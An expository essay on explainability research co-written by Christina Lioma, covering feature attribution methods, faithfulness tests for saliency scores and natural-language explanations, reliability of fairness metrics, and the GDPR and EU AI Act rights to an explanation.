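# Christina Lioma's work on explaining machine learning models

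## Who Christina Lioma is and why they want models explained

Christina Lioma is a professor of computer science at the University of Copenhagen who works on information retrieval (how search engines find and rank documents), recommender systems and language models. Since 2020, Lioma has co-written a series of papers on explainability, the study of how to tell people why a machine learning model made a particular prediction. A neural network computes its output using millions of numerical parameters that nobody can read as reasons, so researchers have developed methods to recover or approximate the reasons. These methods often contradict one another, and much of the Copenhagen work is about which of their results to believe.

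Lioma worked on retrieval before explanation. Lioma's *Publications* page lists a 2004 master's thesis on text summarisation at Manchester, a 2008 doctorate on retrieval at Glasgow, and a 2019 higher doctorate at Copenhagen, also on retrieval. The first titles about explanation date from 2020. Some of Lioma's funding since then also concerns explanation. *Externally Funded Research Projects* lists an explainable recommender for insurance (2021–2024, 1.5 million Danish kroner from the insurer Alka Forsikring and the university) and a project with the Faculty of Law on error and accountability in digitised public decisions (2021–2024, 1.7 million kroner from the university). A grant of 100 million kroner from the Villum and Velux Foundations funds Algorithms, Data, Democracy, a ten-year programme with five other Danish universities.

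Lioma wrote nearly all the explanation papers with other researchers, who usually led them. Pepa Atanasova is the first author on the papers about text classification and fact checking, written with Isabelle Augenstein and Jakob Grue Simonsen. Sara Vera Marjanović led a study of explanations under noisy input. Simone Borg Bruun and Ervin Dervishaj are the first authors on the papers about recommendation. Maria Maistro worked with both of them, and Tuukka Ruotsalo worked with Dervishaj.

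### Three kinds of explanation

In *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024) use a one-line film review as an example: "an artful intelligent film that stays within the confines of a well-established genre". Suppose a classifier labels it positive and someone asks why.

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a number, called a saliency score. It might give 0.5 to "artful", 0.4 to "intelligent" and almost nothing to "that". A counterfactual is a changed input for which the model makes a different prediction. If replacing "artful intelligent" with "clumsy dull" turns the label negative, the altered review is a counterfactual, and the swap indicates what mattered. A natural language explanation is free text that a model generates, such as "The reviewer praises the film as artful and intelligent." It can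 use words that aren't in the review, which usually makes it easier to read than a row of scores but also harder to check, as Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*.

The attribution and the sentence above are both plausible, meaning that they agree with the reasons people would give. But suppose the word "genre" happened to occur mostly in favourable reviews in the training data, and the classifier learned to base the label on that word alone. The label would then flip if "genre" were deleted, but not if "artful" and "intelligent" were. The attribution and the sentence would still be convincing, but both would be wrong about the model. They would lack faithfulness, which is how far an explanation reflects what actually led the model to its prediction. An attribution that put all its weight on "genre" would look absurd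 to a reader, but it would be faithful and would expose a defect in the classifier.

Anyone with access to the model can partly check a counterfactual by running the changed text and seeing whether the label changes. But Atanasova and colleagues concede that an edit can shift a model's attention to another part of the input, in which case the edited words are not themselves the reason.

Plausibility is the easier of the two properties to measure. Researchers ask people to mark the words that justify a label (a rationale) and compare the marks with the explanation's scores. Faithfulness usually has no such reference to compare against, because nobody knows the model's true reasons. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) use agreement with human rationales as one of several measures, but accept that a high score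 need not mean the explanation is right about the model. They keep the measure because they assume people will find explanations that match human rationales easier to follow. That assumption is reasonable, but agreement with annotators does not test it.

### The reasons the papers give

The introductions to these papers give several reasons for explaining models. In their 2020 comparison of attribution methods, Atanasova and colleagues first argue that insight into a model's reasons has already proved essential for finding flaws and biases in medical diagnosis and judicial sentencing. They cite earlier work for both examples and add none of their own, since their experiments use film reviews, tweets and sentence pairs. They also point to European law, which they say has mandated a right to an explanation.

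The later papers put more weight on trust, but they use the word slightly differently. In the 2023 faithfulness tests, explanations are evidence of whether a model is trustworthy, so a good explanation could well lower someone's confidence in it. Marjanović and colleagues start from the problem that language models perpetuate discrimination and make things up, and write that using them safely requires instilling "a level of trust" in their output. Read literally, an explanation that raised trust whatever the model was doing would meet that aim but defeat its purpose. They guard against this reading by asking when a particular explanation deserves belief.

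Both papers warn that explanations can do harm. Atanasova and colleagues warn that unfaithful explanations can hide flaws and biases. They cite a 2018 result by Adebayo and colleagues that certain widely used saliency methods can produce maps that do not depend at all on the model's parameters or its training data. Other researchers they cite have manipulated saliency maps to hide a classifier's gender and racial bias. Marjanović and colleagues are concerned with how explanations affect the people who read them, and cite studies in which explanations made people rely too heavily on a model or gave them a false sense of understanding the whole task. In one case, people working with the AI did worse than without it.

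So the case for explanations depends on their being faithful and on people using them well. The legal argument seems at first not to depend on either.

### What European law requires

The 2020 paper presented a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" as settled, but the binding text of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 data protection law, left it open to argument at the time. The quoted words come from recital 71, in the preamble. Recitals guide courts in interpreting a regulation but create no duties of their own. Among the binding articles, Article 22 requires an organisation that takes certain fully automated decisions to let the person obtain human intervention, state a view and contest the outcome, but it does not list an explanation. Article 15(1)(h) separately entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

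In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet found her creditworthiness insufficient. When she asked how the assessment was made, the firm claimed trade secrecy. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that Article 15(1)(h) gives people in her position "a genuine right to an explanation". The organisation must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. Neither handing over an algorithm nor describing every step in detail satisfies that duty. The court added that, for credit profiles, a national court could accept information on how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual in the sense used above. A firm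 that claims a trade secret must show the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

The phrase "actually applied" brings the law closer to the research than it was when the 2020 paper appeared. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that the firm's account was contrary to the facts. The information the customer received implied very good credit standing, but the profiling behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that, if such a discrepancy is established, the firm must explain how the actual result came about, so a plausible account of some other calculation is not enough. The judgment prescribes no test for distinguishing such an account from an explanation of the actual calculation, which is the problem Lioma's co-authors work on. The ruling also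 concerns only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, so it does not cover a sentiment label on a film review.

The EU's AI Act adds a second right to an explanation, reproduced on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page. The explanation must come from the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system. The right covers decisions based on output from most types of "high-risk" system listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those used in employment, education or access to essential services. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 covers decisions in which a human took part, but it applies only to the extent that no other EU law already grants the right. It also requires less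 explanation of the model. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, which might be possible without knowing why the model produced its output.

Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date and the one Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gave for the article in a consumer manual. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk rules in Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement does not seem to cover it, though this is an inference from its position. Its practical value is doubtful for now because the postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act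 Implementation Timeline* (2026). The Act also mostly does not apply to high-risk systems already on the market before the new date unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

### Whether explanations help people decide

A right to an explanation is more useful if explanations improve decisions. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) tested whether they do, using a placebo control, which most earlier studies lacked. They recruited 796 people on Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, and showed each person ten pairs of models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings. One model in each pair had learned from New York listings and the other from Los Angeles listings. Both models then priced flats in New York, where the Los Angeles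 model predictably did worse. Participants had to use bar charts of feature importance to pick the model that would be more accurate in the real world.

Each participant saw charts from a single source. Two sources were simple linear models, ridge and lasso regression, whose weights served as the explanation. A third was SHAP, a widely used method that divides a prediction among the input features. The placebo charts showed random numbers. Half the conditions used a "dense" set of 19 features, and the other half used a "sparse" set with eight more, most of them yes-or-no categories. The percentages of correct choices were as follows.

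| Data | SHAP | Lasso | Ridge | Random (placebo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 52.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 | 49.5 |
| Sparse | 69.5 | 54.3 | 46.7 | 60.2 |
| Both | 61.6 | 54.2 | 50.9 | 54.8 |

SHAP beat the placebo by about seven points overall, 3.1 on the dense data and 9.3 on the sparse. On the sparse data, people given ridge explanations scored 13.5 points lower than people given the placebo. The placebo's score of 60.2 per cent is odd, because its random bars carry no information. Dinu and colleagues suspect that participants relied on the prediction error shown beside each chart, which gives the right answer in six of the ten sparse examples and five of the ten dense ones. The lasso charts scored 54 per cent, which a reader might have taken for a small success without the placebo for comparison.

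The experiment is narrow. Novices chose between two models that predicted prices from tables, which differs from judging one prediction about a text. The researchers say that this is all they measured. The result still counts against the assumption that any explanation is better than none, and it is consistent with the warnings about over-reliance in the 2024 noise study.

Dinu and colleagues want more experiments with people to evaluate explanations, but Atanasova and colleagues, in their 2020 paper, distrust human evaluation because annotators agree poorly with one another and tend to reward explanations that look reasonable and appealing, whatever the method's properties. This objection applies more to studies that ask people to rate explanations than to the Airbnb task, where each choice was right or wrong. But such a task measures usefulness, and a faithful explanation can still fail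 to help a novice, so neither kind of test can replace the other.

### Lioma's questions and the metrics for responsible AI

The University of Copenhagen's *Inference & Retrieval Lab* page lists Lioma's research interests as questions, without answering them. Those on explainability are about how to generate and measure explanations reliably, how to feed them back into a model's inference, and how to communicate them to different audiences. Those on responsible AI are about how to reduce the misalignment of a model's output with human instructions, how to encode human values in models, and how to explain risks and safeguards to the public. Another group also concerns measurement, covering benchmarks, poor metrics and bias.

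In *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025), Lioma and her co-authors argue that developers track progress in responsible AI with numerical scores but rarely examine the scores themselves. Their evidence comes from research on fairness in recommender systems. An unfair system might be a job site that shows women only lower-paid posts, or a citation tool that serves computer scientists well and scholars of Nordic studies badly. Researchers have used more than 30 metrics for this kind of fairness. In earlier studies, the team found that some of these metrics fail on certain inputs because they divide by zero, and that others give scores close to "perfectly fair" however unfair the recommendations are.

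A subtler fault is that some metrics cannot produce every score in their stated range. For example, a metric might supposedly run from 0 (fairest) to 1 (unfairest) but in practice only produce values between 0.3 and 0.6. A system scoring 0.5 looks middling, but rescaling its score to the reachable range gives (0.5 − 0.3) / (0.6 − 0.3), or about 0.67, two thirds of the way to the worst possible result. The team corrected several published metrics in this way. The correction requires the true minimum and maximum, and for some metrics nobody knew which inputs would produce them. The researchers also found that measuring fairness between groups does not replace measuring fairness between individuals, so an evaluation needs both.

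From this Rampisela and colleagues draw five questions for anyone who proposes a metric:

- Which inputs must it exclude to avoid invalid operations?
- What is its range, and how should people read it?
- Which inputs produce the lowest and highest scores?
- How sensitive is it to changes in the input?
- Does it merely repeat the verdict of an existing metric?

They call these questions a bare minimum and say that they apply to a broad spectrum of AI applications, although the supporting studies all concern recommender systems. The questions are not specific to fairness and could also be asked about a score for the faithfulness of an explanation. They also object that policy discussions often leave out evaluation metrics, even though regulation depends on quantification. They propose that technical researchers, social scientists, ethicists, users and governments first audit the existing metrics,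 then work out together which ones belong in AI rules.

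## Choosing and testing explanations that score the words of an input

Feature attribution methods often rank the words of the same sentence differently, so anyone who wants to explain a prediction has to choose between them. Three of Lioma's co-authored papers are relevant to that choice.

### How the methods arrive at a score

Gradient methods measure how much the model's output would change if the numbers that represent a word changed very slightly. A neural model typically represents each word by several hundred numbers, so these methods produce several hundred values per word and have to combine them into one score. Averaging lets opposite signs cancel, so 0.3 and −0.3 give 0. The L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares, gives about 0.42 for the same pair, but it is never negative, so it cannot show whether a word counted for or against the label. Saliency, the simplest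 gradient method, uses the gradient itself. InputXGradient multiplies the gradient by the input, and Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients at certain points in the network.

Occlusion replaces one word at a time with a blank and records the change in the output. Shapley value sampling tries random combinations of words and averages how much the output changes when a given word is added. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the text, fits a simple linear model to the results and uses that model's weights as scores.

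These procedures can disagree even when each one works as intended. Suppose that either "artful" or "intelligent" is enough to make the film review in the previous section positive. Occlusion removes one word at a time, so the other word keeps the output almost unchanged and both score near zero. Shapley sampling also tests combinations that contain neither word, so it gives credit to both. In their survey of such methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many disagreements to choices such as what a missing feature means and what the method compares the input with. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

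### Five properties and how to measure them

In their 2020 study, Atanasova and colleagues tested the methods above on three datasets that come with human rationales. One is e-SNLI, where the model must decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The others are film reviews, averaging 835 tokens (words or pieces of words), and tweets labelled by sentiment. For each dataset, they trained a convolutional network, an LSTM (a network that reads a text word by word) and the Transformer model BERT, five times each from different random starting points. They measured five properties.

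Agreement with human rationales is the average precision of the saliency ranking, which is high when the words people marked rank near the top. Average precision is not comparable across datasets. Random saliency scores reach 0.573 on the tweets, where people marked about half the words, but only 0.079 on the film reviews, where they marked about 7 per cent.

Confidence indication is how well the scores predict the model's confidence. The researchers took the difference between a word's scores for the predicted label and for the other labels, used a regression to predict the model's confidence from these differences, and measured the average error. BERT was nearly always confident, so the regression could do well by always guessing the average. To prevent this, they repeated the rarer low-confidence examples until every level of confidence was equally common.

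To measure faithfulness, they masked words from most to least salient and recorded how far the classifier's performance fell. Suppose that masking 0, 50 and 100 per cent of the words lowers the score by 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The area under this curve is 0.5 × (0 + 0.4)/2 + 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.6)/2 = 0.35. If a random order gives drops of 0, 0.2 and 0.6, the area is 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25. Both orders end with the same drop because every word is masked, but the saliency order lowers the score sooner. The paper uses steps of 10 per cent. Lower values are better in its results table, so the table seems to report the area under the performance that remains. With a starting score of 0.9, the two areas would then be 0.55 and 0.65. A weakness of the test is that the classifier saw nothing like half-masked text in training, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input. Comparing the result with a random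 order partly controls for this.

The last two properties are rationale consistency and dataset consistency. Rationale consistency compares pairs of models with the same architecture on the same text, including models with random, untrained weights. If two models have similar internal activations, a good method should give them similar scores. The measure is the rank correlation between the differences in activations and the differences in scores. Dataset consistency does the same for pairs of texts in one model, using 4,000 pairs per dataset, half of them chosen for their shared words. Average activations are a crude proxy for how a model reaches its predictions, and one result casts doubt on the rationale consistency measure. For the convolutional network on film reviews, random scores reached a rationale consistency of 0.43, higher than the 0.33 of InputXGradient with averaging.

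### What the 2020 comparison found

The paper summarises each method by rescaling the five measures to a 0–1 scale and averaging them. These are the results for the Transformer, with two of the five measures shown separately. "Left after masking" is the faithfulness measure, and lower is better.

| Method | e-SNLI: mean of five | e-SNLI: human agreement | e-SNLI: left after masking | Films: mean of five | Films: human agreement | Films: left after masking |
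|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.201 | 0.297 | 56.1 | 0.517 | 0.079 | 49.3 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.479 | 0.511 | 56.1 | 0.481 | 0.168 | 65.8 |
| Occlusion | 0.523 | 0.537 | 55.2 | 0.323 | 0.091 | 69.0 |
| LIME | 0.809 | 0.465 | 48.1 | 0.604 | 0.127 | 59.0 |
| InputXGradient, L2 | 0.796 | 0.624 | 37.1 | 0.676 | 0.193 | 50.2 |
| InputXGradient, averaged | 0.364 | 0.356 | 57.0 | 0.432 | 0.118 | 64.5 |

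A gradient method came first or second in all nine combinations of dataset and architecture, so Atanasova and colleagues recommend gradient methods. These methods also take little computation. On e-SNLI with the Transformer, Shapley sampling needed about 330 times as much computation as a gradient method, and LIME about four times as much. But the recommendation depends on an easily overlooked choice between the L2 norm and averaging. InputXGradient scores 0.796 on e-SNLI with the L2 norm and 0.364 with averaging, a bigger gap than the one between the best gradient method and occlusion.

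The mean also hides differences between the measures it combines. LIME has a narrowly higher mean on e-SNLI, but InputXGradient with the L2 norm clearly beats it on both human agreement and faithfulness. LIME makes up the difference on confidence indication and rationale consistency, where its correlation is 0.52 against 0.31. Someone looking for a hidden flaw in a classifier should care mostly about faithfulness and would choose the wrong method by following the mean. Including human agreement in the mean can also penalise a method for correctly exposing such a flaw, as it would with the attribution in the previous section that revealed a classifier's reliance on "genre". The study found that faithfulness and human agreement do not reliably go together, which is a reason to report them separately.

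The film reviews are the awkward case. Shapley sampling (0.481) and occlusion (0.323) have lower means than random scores (0.517). Random scores do well partly because nothing else does much better on faithfulness. The best method leaves 49.05 after masking and random scores leave 49.26, a negligible difference when the gradient methods' results vary by about 9 points between training runs. So for the Transformer on long texts, the study gives no good evidence that any of these methods finds the words that matter most to the model. (Shapley sampling's faithfulness on e-SNLI is identical to the random figure, down to the standard deviation, which may be a copying error.)

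### Training a model to have the properties

The same four researchers next tried to build the properties into a model. In *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2021; published in the AAAI conference proceedings in 2022), they trained BERT to predict a label and, at the same time, select the sentences that justify it. Atanasova's doctoral thesis, *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), which Lioma co-supervised, includes this paper and the 2020 study as chapters.

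The model learned from human rationales, and the researchers added three training objectives. The faithfulness objective rewards a selection if the chosen sentences alone give the original label and the remaining sentences do not, and it penalises choosing too many or too few sentences. The data consistency objective masks random words and penalises changes in the sentence scores. The confidence objective penalises the model when the sentence scores poorly predict its confidence in the label. The researchers left out human agreement because the rationales already covered it, and rationale consistency because it requires training a second model.

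The tests used three datasets: FEVER, where the model checks a claim against a document; MultiRC, where it judges an answer to a question about a text; and film reviews. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, measures the overlap between the selected sentences and the human rationales. With the best objective for each dataset, it rose from 93.9 to 94.4 on FEVER, from 78.3 to 79.6 on MultiRC and from 73.8 to 74.9 on the reviews. The paper's text reports gains of up to 2.5 points, but the largest gain in its table is 1.3, and the gain on the reviews is about as large as the variation between runs. Label prediction improved more on the reviews, where its F1 rose from 87.4 to 90.0.

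The faithfulness results on FEVER are harder to interpret. With the new objective, the model predicted the same label from the selected sentences alone in 97.4 per cent of cases, up from 85.1. But it also predicted the same label in 83.6 per cent of cases when the researchers removed those sentences and kept the rest. Some documents contain several passages that are each enough to decide the claim, which would explain part of this. The model may also have often needed no evidence, since without the new objectives it reached an F1 of 75.6 from the claim alone, compared with 89.3 when it had the document. In such cases the selected sentences would justify the label to a reader without having caused it. Training for data consistency lowered the claim-only F1 to 68.2, which the researchers take as a sign that the model relied more on the evidence, although its claim-only accuracy hardly changed.

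The three objectives did not make up for the loss of supervision from human rationales. Without it, overlap with those rationales on FEVER fell from 93.9 to 56.1, and the best objective raised it only to 57.5. On the film reviews, the faithfulness objective helped more, raising overlap from 50.0 to 64.6, but this was still well below the 73.8 reached with supervision. An explanation with low overlap can still be faithful, but in fact checking the human rationale is the passage that supports or refutes the claim, so a model that ignores it probably relies on a shortcut.

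### Explanations of noisy text

The 2020 study rates a method over a whole dataset, so its ratings don't show whether a user should believe one particular explanation. Marjanović and colleagues therefore examined whether high uncertainty in a model's predicted label might indicate a worse explanation.

They tested BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA, GPT-2 and OPT, with between 110 and 350 million parameters, and damaged between 5 and 95 per cent of the words in a text. The seven kinds of damage were inserted characters, swapped characters, typing errors from hitting a neighbouring key, "leetspeak" (digits and symbols for letters), synonyms, and replacement by either a mask or an unknown-word marker. The explanations came from four gradient methods, namely InputXGradient, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over slightly blurred copies of the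 input, and Integrated Gradients adds them up along a path from a neutral baseline to the input. The researchers chose only gradient methods, partly because of the 2020 results and partly because a method like LIME approximates the model and so adds uncertainty. The study therefore cannot show whether gradient methods handle noise better than the alternatives.

They measured uncertainty from how evenly the model spread its probability over the labels and, separately, from repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off. For the texts that the model had labelled correctly, they then correlated uncertainty with plausibility, which is how well an explanation agrees with human rationales. A strong negative correlation would have made high uncertainty a useful warning of implausible explanations. The ranges below cover all models and methods and both measures of uncertainty.

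| Dataset | Annotated test items | Correlation on clean text | Correlation with noisy text included |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 62 | −0.37 to 0.12 | −0.38 to 0.00 |
| SemEval (tweets) | 1,659 | 0.18 to 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 1,142 | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.10 to 0.45 |

Only the film reviews show the expected direction, and that dataset has just 62 annotated items. With so few, a correlation weaker than about 0.25 is hard to distinguish from chance, and nearly all the correlations on clean text are weaker than that. The noisy versions add data points, but they come from the same 62 sentences. On the other two datasets, explanations tended to agree with people slightly more when the model was less sure. Marjanović and colleagues suggest that training on messy social media text teaches models to find the important words even when uncertain. This is a guess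 based on three datasets that also differ in task and difficulty, and they did not test it by training the same model with and without noise.

A second possible warning sign is instability, meaning how much the saliency scores change when 5 per cent of the words are changed. Integrated Gradients was the most stable method for BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, and SmoothGrad was the most stable for GPT-2 and OPT. But SmoothGrad's scores for those two models agreed poorly with human rationales even before any words were changed, so its stability is not a reason to choose it for them. The researchers argue that instability can still be informative, because the kinds of noise that changed the scores most also tended to reduce the model's accuracy.

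One result seems to conflict with the case for gradients. The models performed worse after damage to words that people had marked than after damage to words ranked by gradient. Beyond 5 per cent noise, using the gradient ranking did about as much harm as using a random one. The ranking came from a different gradient technique than those in the 2020 study, so the result does not directly contradict that study, but it suggests that gradient-based methods should not be recommended as a group.

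### The impossibility theorems

A more basic objection is that users may learn very little of what they want to know from some attribution scores. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

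Suppose a model with a single feature outputs 0.9 for the input and 0.4 for the baseline. Completeness then requires that feature's score to be 0.5. The score depends only on these two outputs, so the output may be rising, falling or flat at the input as the feature increases. Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many features. For any score and any behaviour near the input, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains a model that has both. A user who sees only the score therefore cannot be sure of doing better than a random guess about whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the feature affects the output locally at all.

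The theorem covers Integrated Gradients, which the noise study recommends for smaller models, and exact Shapley values, which Shapley sampling approximates. It does not cover plain gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME or occlusion. Occlusion scores need not add up to any particular total, as the "artful" and "intelligent" example showed. Sarpong and Commey overstate the result when they describe it as a limit on every attribution method.

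Methods the theorem doesn't cover can also be unreliable. In experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the images. The researchers also prove that gradients reliably detect sensitivity to sufficiently small changes, but this guarantee is of limited use for text, where replacing a word is a discrete change that can't be made arbitrarily small.

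How much the theorem undermines the Copenhagen results depends on the question being asked. The theorem concerns small changes around an input and assumes that the baseline lies further away, while the masking test removes words altogether, which is closer to moving them to the baseline. A method could fail to predict the effect of small changes and still do well on the masking test. The theorem also concerns the worst case among possible models, and the accompanying experiments included no text. Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to state the exact question first and then, where possible, answer it by running the model on changed inputs. This can take many runs. In one of their examples, checking ten features for sensitivity takes roughly 20,000.

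### Whether the 2020 ranking still holds

A later Copenhagen study, which did not involve Lioma, suggests the ranking may be less general. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and attention (the weights by which a Transformer combines words) on two Transformers, BERT and BART, using fact-checking and sentence-pair tasks. Attention and Shapley values beat Integrated Gradients on comprehensiveness, which measures how often removing the top-scoring words changes the prediction, but no method was best on every property. The study did not test InputXGradient with the L2 norm, so the method favoured in 2020 may still be a good choice, but using gradients does not guarantee a high ranking.

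Sun and colleagues also scored pairs of words and pairs of phrases, since a contradiction between two sentences depends on how their parts relate. Phrase pairs agreed better with human annotations than single words did, and adding them to the input raised a second model's F1 score for reproducing the first model's predictions by up to 7.9 points. But removing them changed the prediction less often, probably because the phrases include words that add context without affecting the model.

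These comparisons do not establish which method to use for current large language models. The largest model in them, OPT, has 350 million parameters, and every task ends in a choice between a few labels. Sun and colleagues left out larger models because of the computing power they require, and the noise study stopped below a billion parameters for the same reason. Sarpong and Commey's recent survey compares the mathematics of the methods but tests no models. Gradients also require access to a model's internals, which companies that offer a model only as an online service generally do not provide. Their users can apply only methods that need just inputs and outputs, such as occlusion, Shapley sampling and LIME, which were usually less faithful in the 2020 study.

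## Writing explanations in plain language and testing their faithfulness

A sentence can explain how certain words led to a model's prediction, while saliency scores can only show which words mattered. Lioma's co-authors first worked on producing such written explanations, then on testing whether they match what the model did.

### Justifying a verdict on a claim

In *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (2020), Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues built a model that gives a verdict on a political claim together with a justification. The verdict is one of six labels, from "true" to "pants on fire". Their data come from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site that publishes a report on each claim, averaging 904 words, and a summary of its reasons, averaging 89.

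The model takes the claim and the report as input, but not the summary. One part scores each sentence of the report and puts the top four into the justification, while another part predicts the verdict. To train the first part, the researchers labelled the four report sentences whose wording best matched PolitiFact's summary as the right answer. So despite the paper's title, the model only copies sentences from the report. Its input is also a finished fact check, in which a journalist has already set out the reasons.

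The researchers trained the two parts separately and then jointly, with layers that let them share some of what they learned. Joint training raised the F1 score for verdicts, averaged over the six labels, from 0.313 to 0.323. With 1,255 test claims, a gain that small could be due to chance. A model that was given PolitiFact's summary instead of the report reached 0.443.

Joint training slightly lowered the justifications' ROUGE-2 score, from 13.51 to 12.90. ROUGE-2 measures how many pairs of consecutive words a text shares with a reference, here PolitiFact's summary. Taking the report's first four sentences scored much lower, at 6.96. Three human judges ranked justifications for 40 claims and, overall, preferred the jointly trained model's to those from separate training. The average ranks were 1.90 for joint training, 2.03 for separate training and 1.58 for PolitiFact's own summaries (1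 is best). But the judges agreed poorly, and one preferred separate training.

In another task, people decided from a justification alone whether the claim was true or false. Both annotators chose the correct answer in 30.0 per cent of cases with the jointly trained model's justifications, 23.7 per cent with the separately trained model's and 40.3 per cent with PolitiFact's summaries. An example in the paper suggests why ROUGE and the judges disagreed. The claim was that over half of 1.3 million temporary mortgage modifications had defaulted. The separately trained model mostly repeated the claim, as PolitiFact's summary did, and got the higher ROUGE score. The jointly trained model included the sentence reporting 699,924 cancellations, which a reader needs to check the claim.

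None of these measures tests faithfulness. ROUGE compares the justification with a journalist's text, and the true-or-false task counted an answer as correct if it matched PolitiFact's verdict, whatever the model had predicted. A justification could therefore score well by supporting a verdict that the model did not give. The part of the model that predicted the verdict took the whole report as input, so it did not have to rely on the four selected sentences. The 2021 study in the previous section added a training objective to address this problem.

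### The counterfactual test

Masking tests for saliency scores rely on each score belonging to a word in the input. Free-text explanations don't score individual words, so Atanasova and colleagues devised two other tests in their 2023 paper. The first inserts a few words into the input. If this changes the label, the explanation of the new label should mention the insertion, and the test counts it as unfaithful if it contains none of the inserted words.

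In the paper's example, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument in a symphony. The second is "A tall person in a suit." The model labels the pair neutral, meaning the second sentence may or may not be true, and its explanation is "Not all men are tall." Changing the second sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit" changes the label to contradiction. The obvious reason is that the man's suit is black, but the new explanation is "A man is not a tall person," which fails the test because it doesn't mention "blue".

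A second model, the editor, finds the insertions. During training, it fills gaps in a text so that the result fits a given label. During the test, it receives a label other than the predicted one and proposes four insertions at each of four random positions. As a baseline, the researchers inserted random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs.

They used three datasets. One is e-SNLI, the sentence-pair task from the previous section. CoS-E has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and ComVE asks which of two sentences violates common sense. The models explaining their predictions were all versions of T5-base, a language model that is small by current standards, in four set-ups:

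- **Joint, label-free:** one model produces the label and an explanation that does not depend on the label.
- **Joint, label-based:** one model produces the label and an explanation that depends on it.
- **Separate, label-free:** one model writes an explanation, and another reads it with the input and chooses the label.
- **Separate, label-based:** one model writes an explanation for every possible label, and another chooses the label it finds most probable given that label's explanation.

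In the separate, label-free set-up on CoS-E, the editor's insertions changed the prediction in 53.83 per cent of test instances. In 86.17 per cent of those, the new explanation did not mention the inserted text, so the editor exposed unfaithful explanations in 46.38 per cent of all instances. Counting instances exposed by random insertions as well raises the figure to 59.04 per cent, the highest in the study.

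The more insertions the researchers try, the more failures they are likely to find, so 59.04 per cent is not an estimate of how many of the model's ordinary explanations are unfaithful. The test also applies to the explanation of the altered input, and the explanation of the original may have been sound. Explanations that paraphrase the insertion seem to be a minor source of error, because the researchers checked 800 instances by hand and found none.

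### Rebuilding the input from the explanation

The second test checks whether the stated reasons are sufficient by building a new input from the explanation and comparing the model's prediction on it with the original prediction.

Many e-SNLI explanations follow templates such as "X is the same as Y", so the researchers used X and Y as the new pair of sentences. One original pair described people talking outside a building and people "having a chat before going into the work building". The model labelled it neutral and generated the explanation that talking does not necessarily mean having a chat. But when given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it predicted that the second sentence follows from the first. The explanation therefore could not account for the neutral label, which may have depended on the detail about work.

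For ComVE, the explanation replaces the sensible sentence. One model correctly rejected "Monkeys have long necks" in favour of a sentence about giraffes, explaining that "Monkeys have short necks." When that explanation became the alternative, the model chose "Monkeys have long necks" over it. The researchers found no comparable rule for CoS-E.

The table gives the percentage of all test instances that failed each test. The insertion figures combine the editor and the random words.

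| Set-up | e-SNLI: insertion | CoS-E: insertion | ComVE: insertion | e-SNLI: reconstruction | ComVE: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, label-free | 34.63 | 51.06 | 48.20 | 7.7 | 36.9 |
| Joint, label-based | 31.05 | 48.62 | 42.90 | 7.8 | 40.3 |
| Separate, label-free | 35.63 | 59.04 | 48.70 | 9.7 | 22.7 |
| Separate, label-based | 37.04 | 52.02 | 51.90 | 9.3 | 28.5 |

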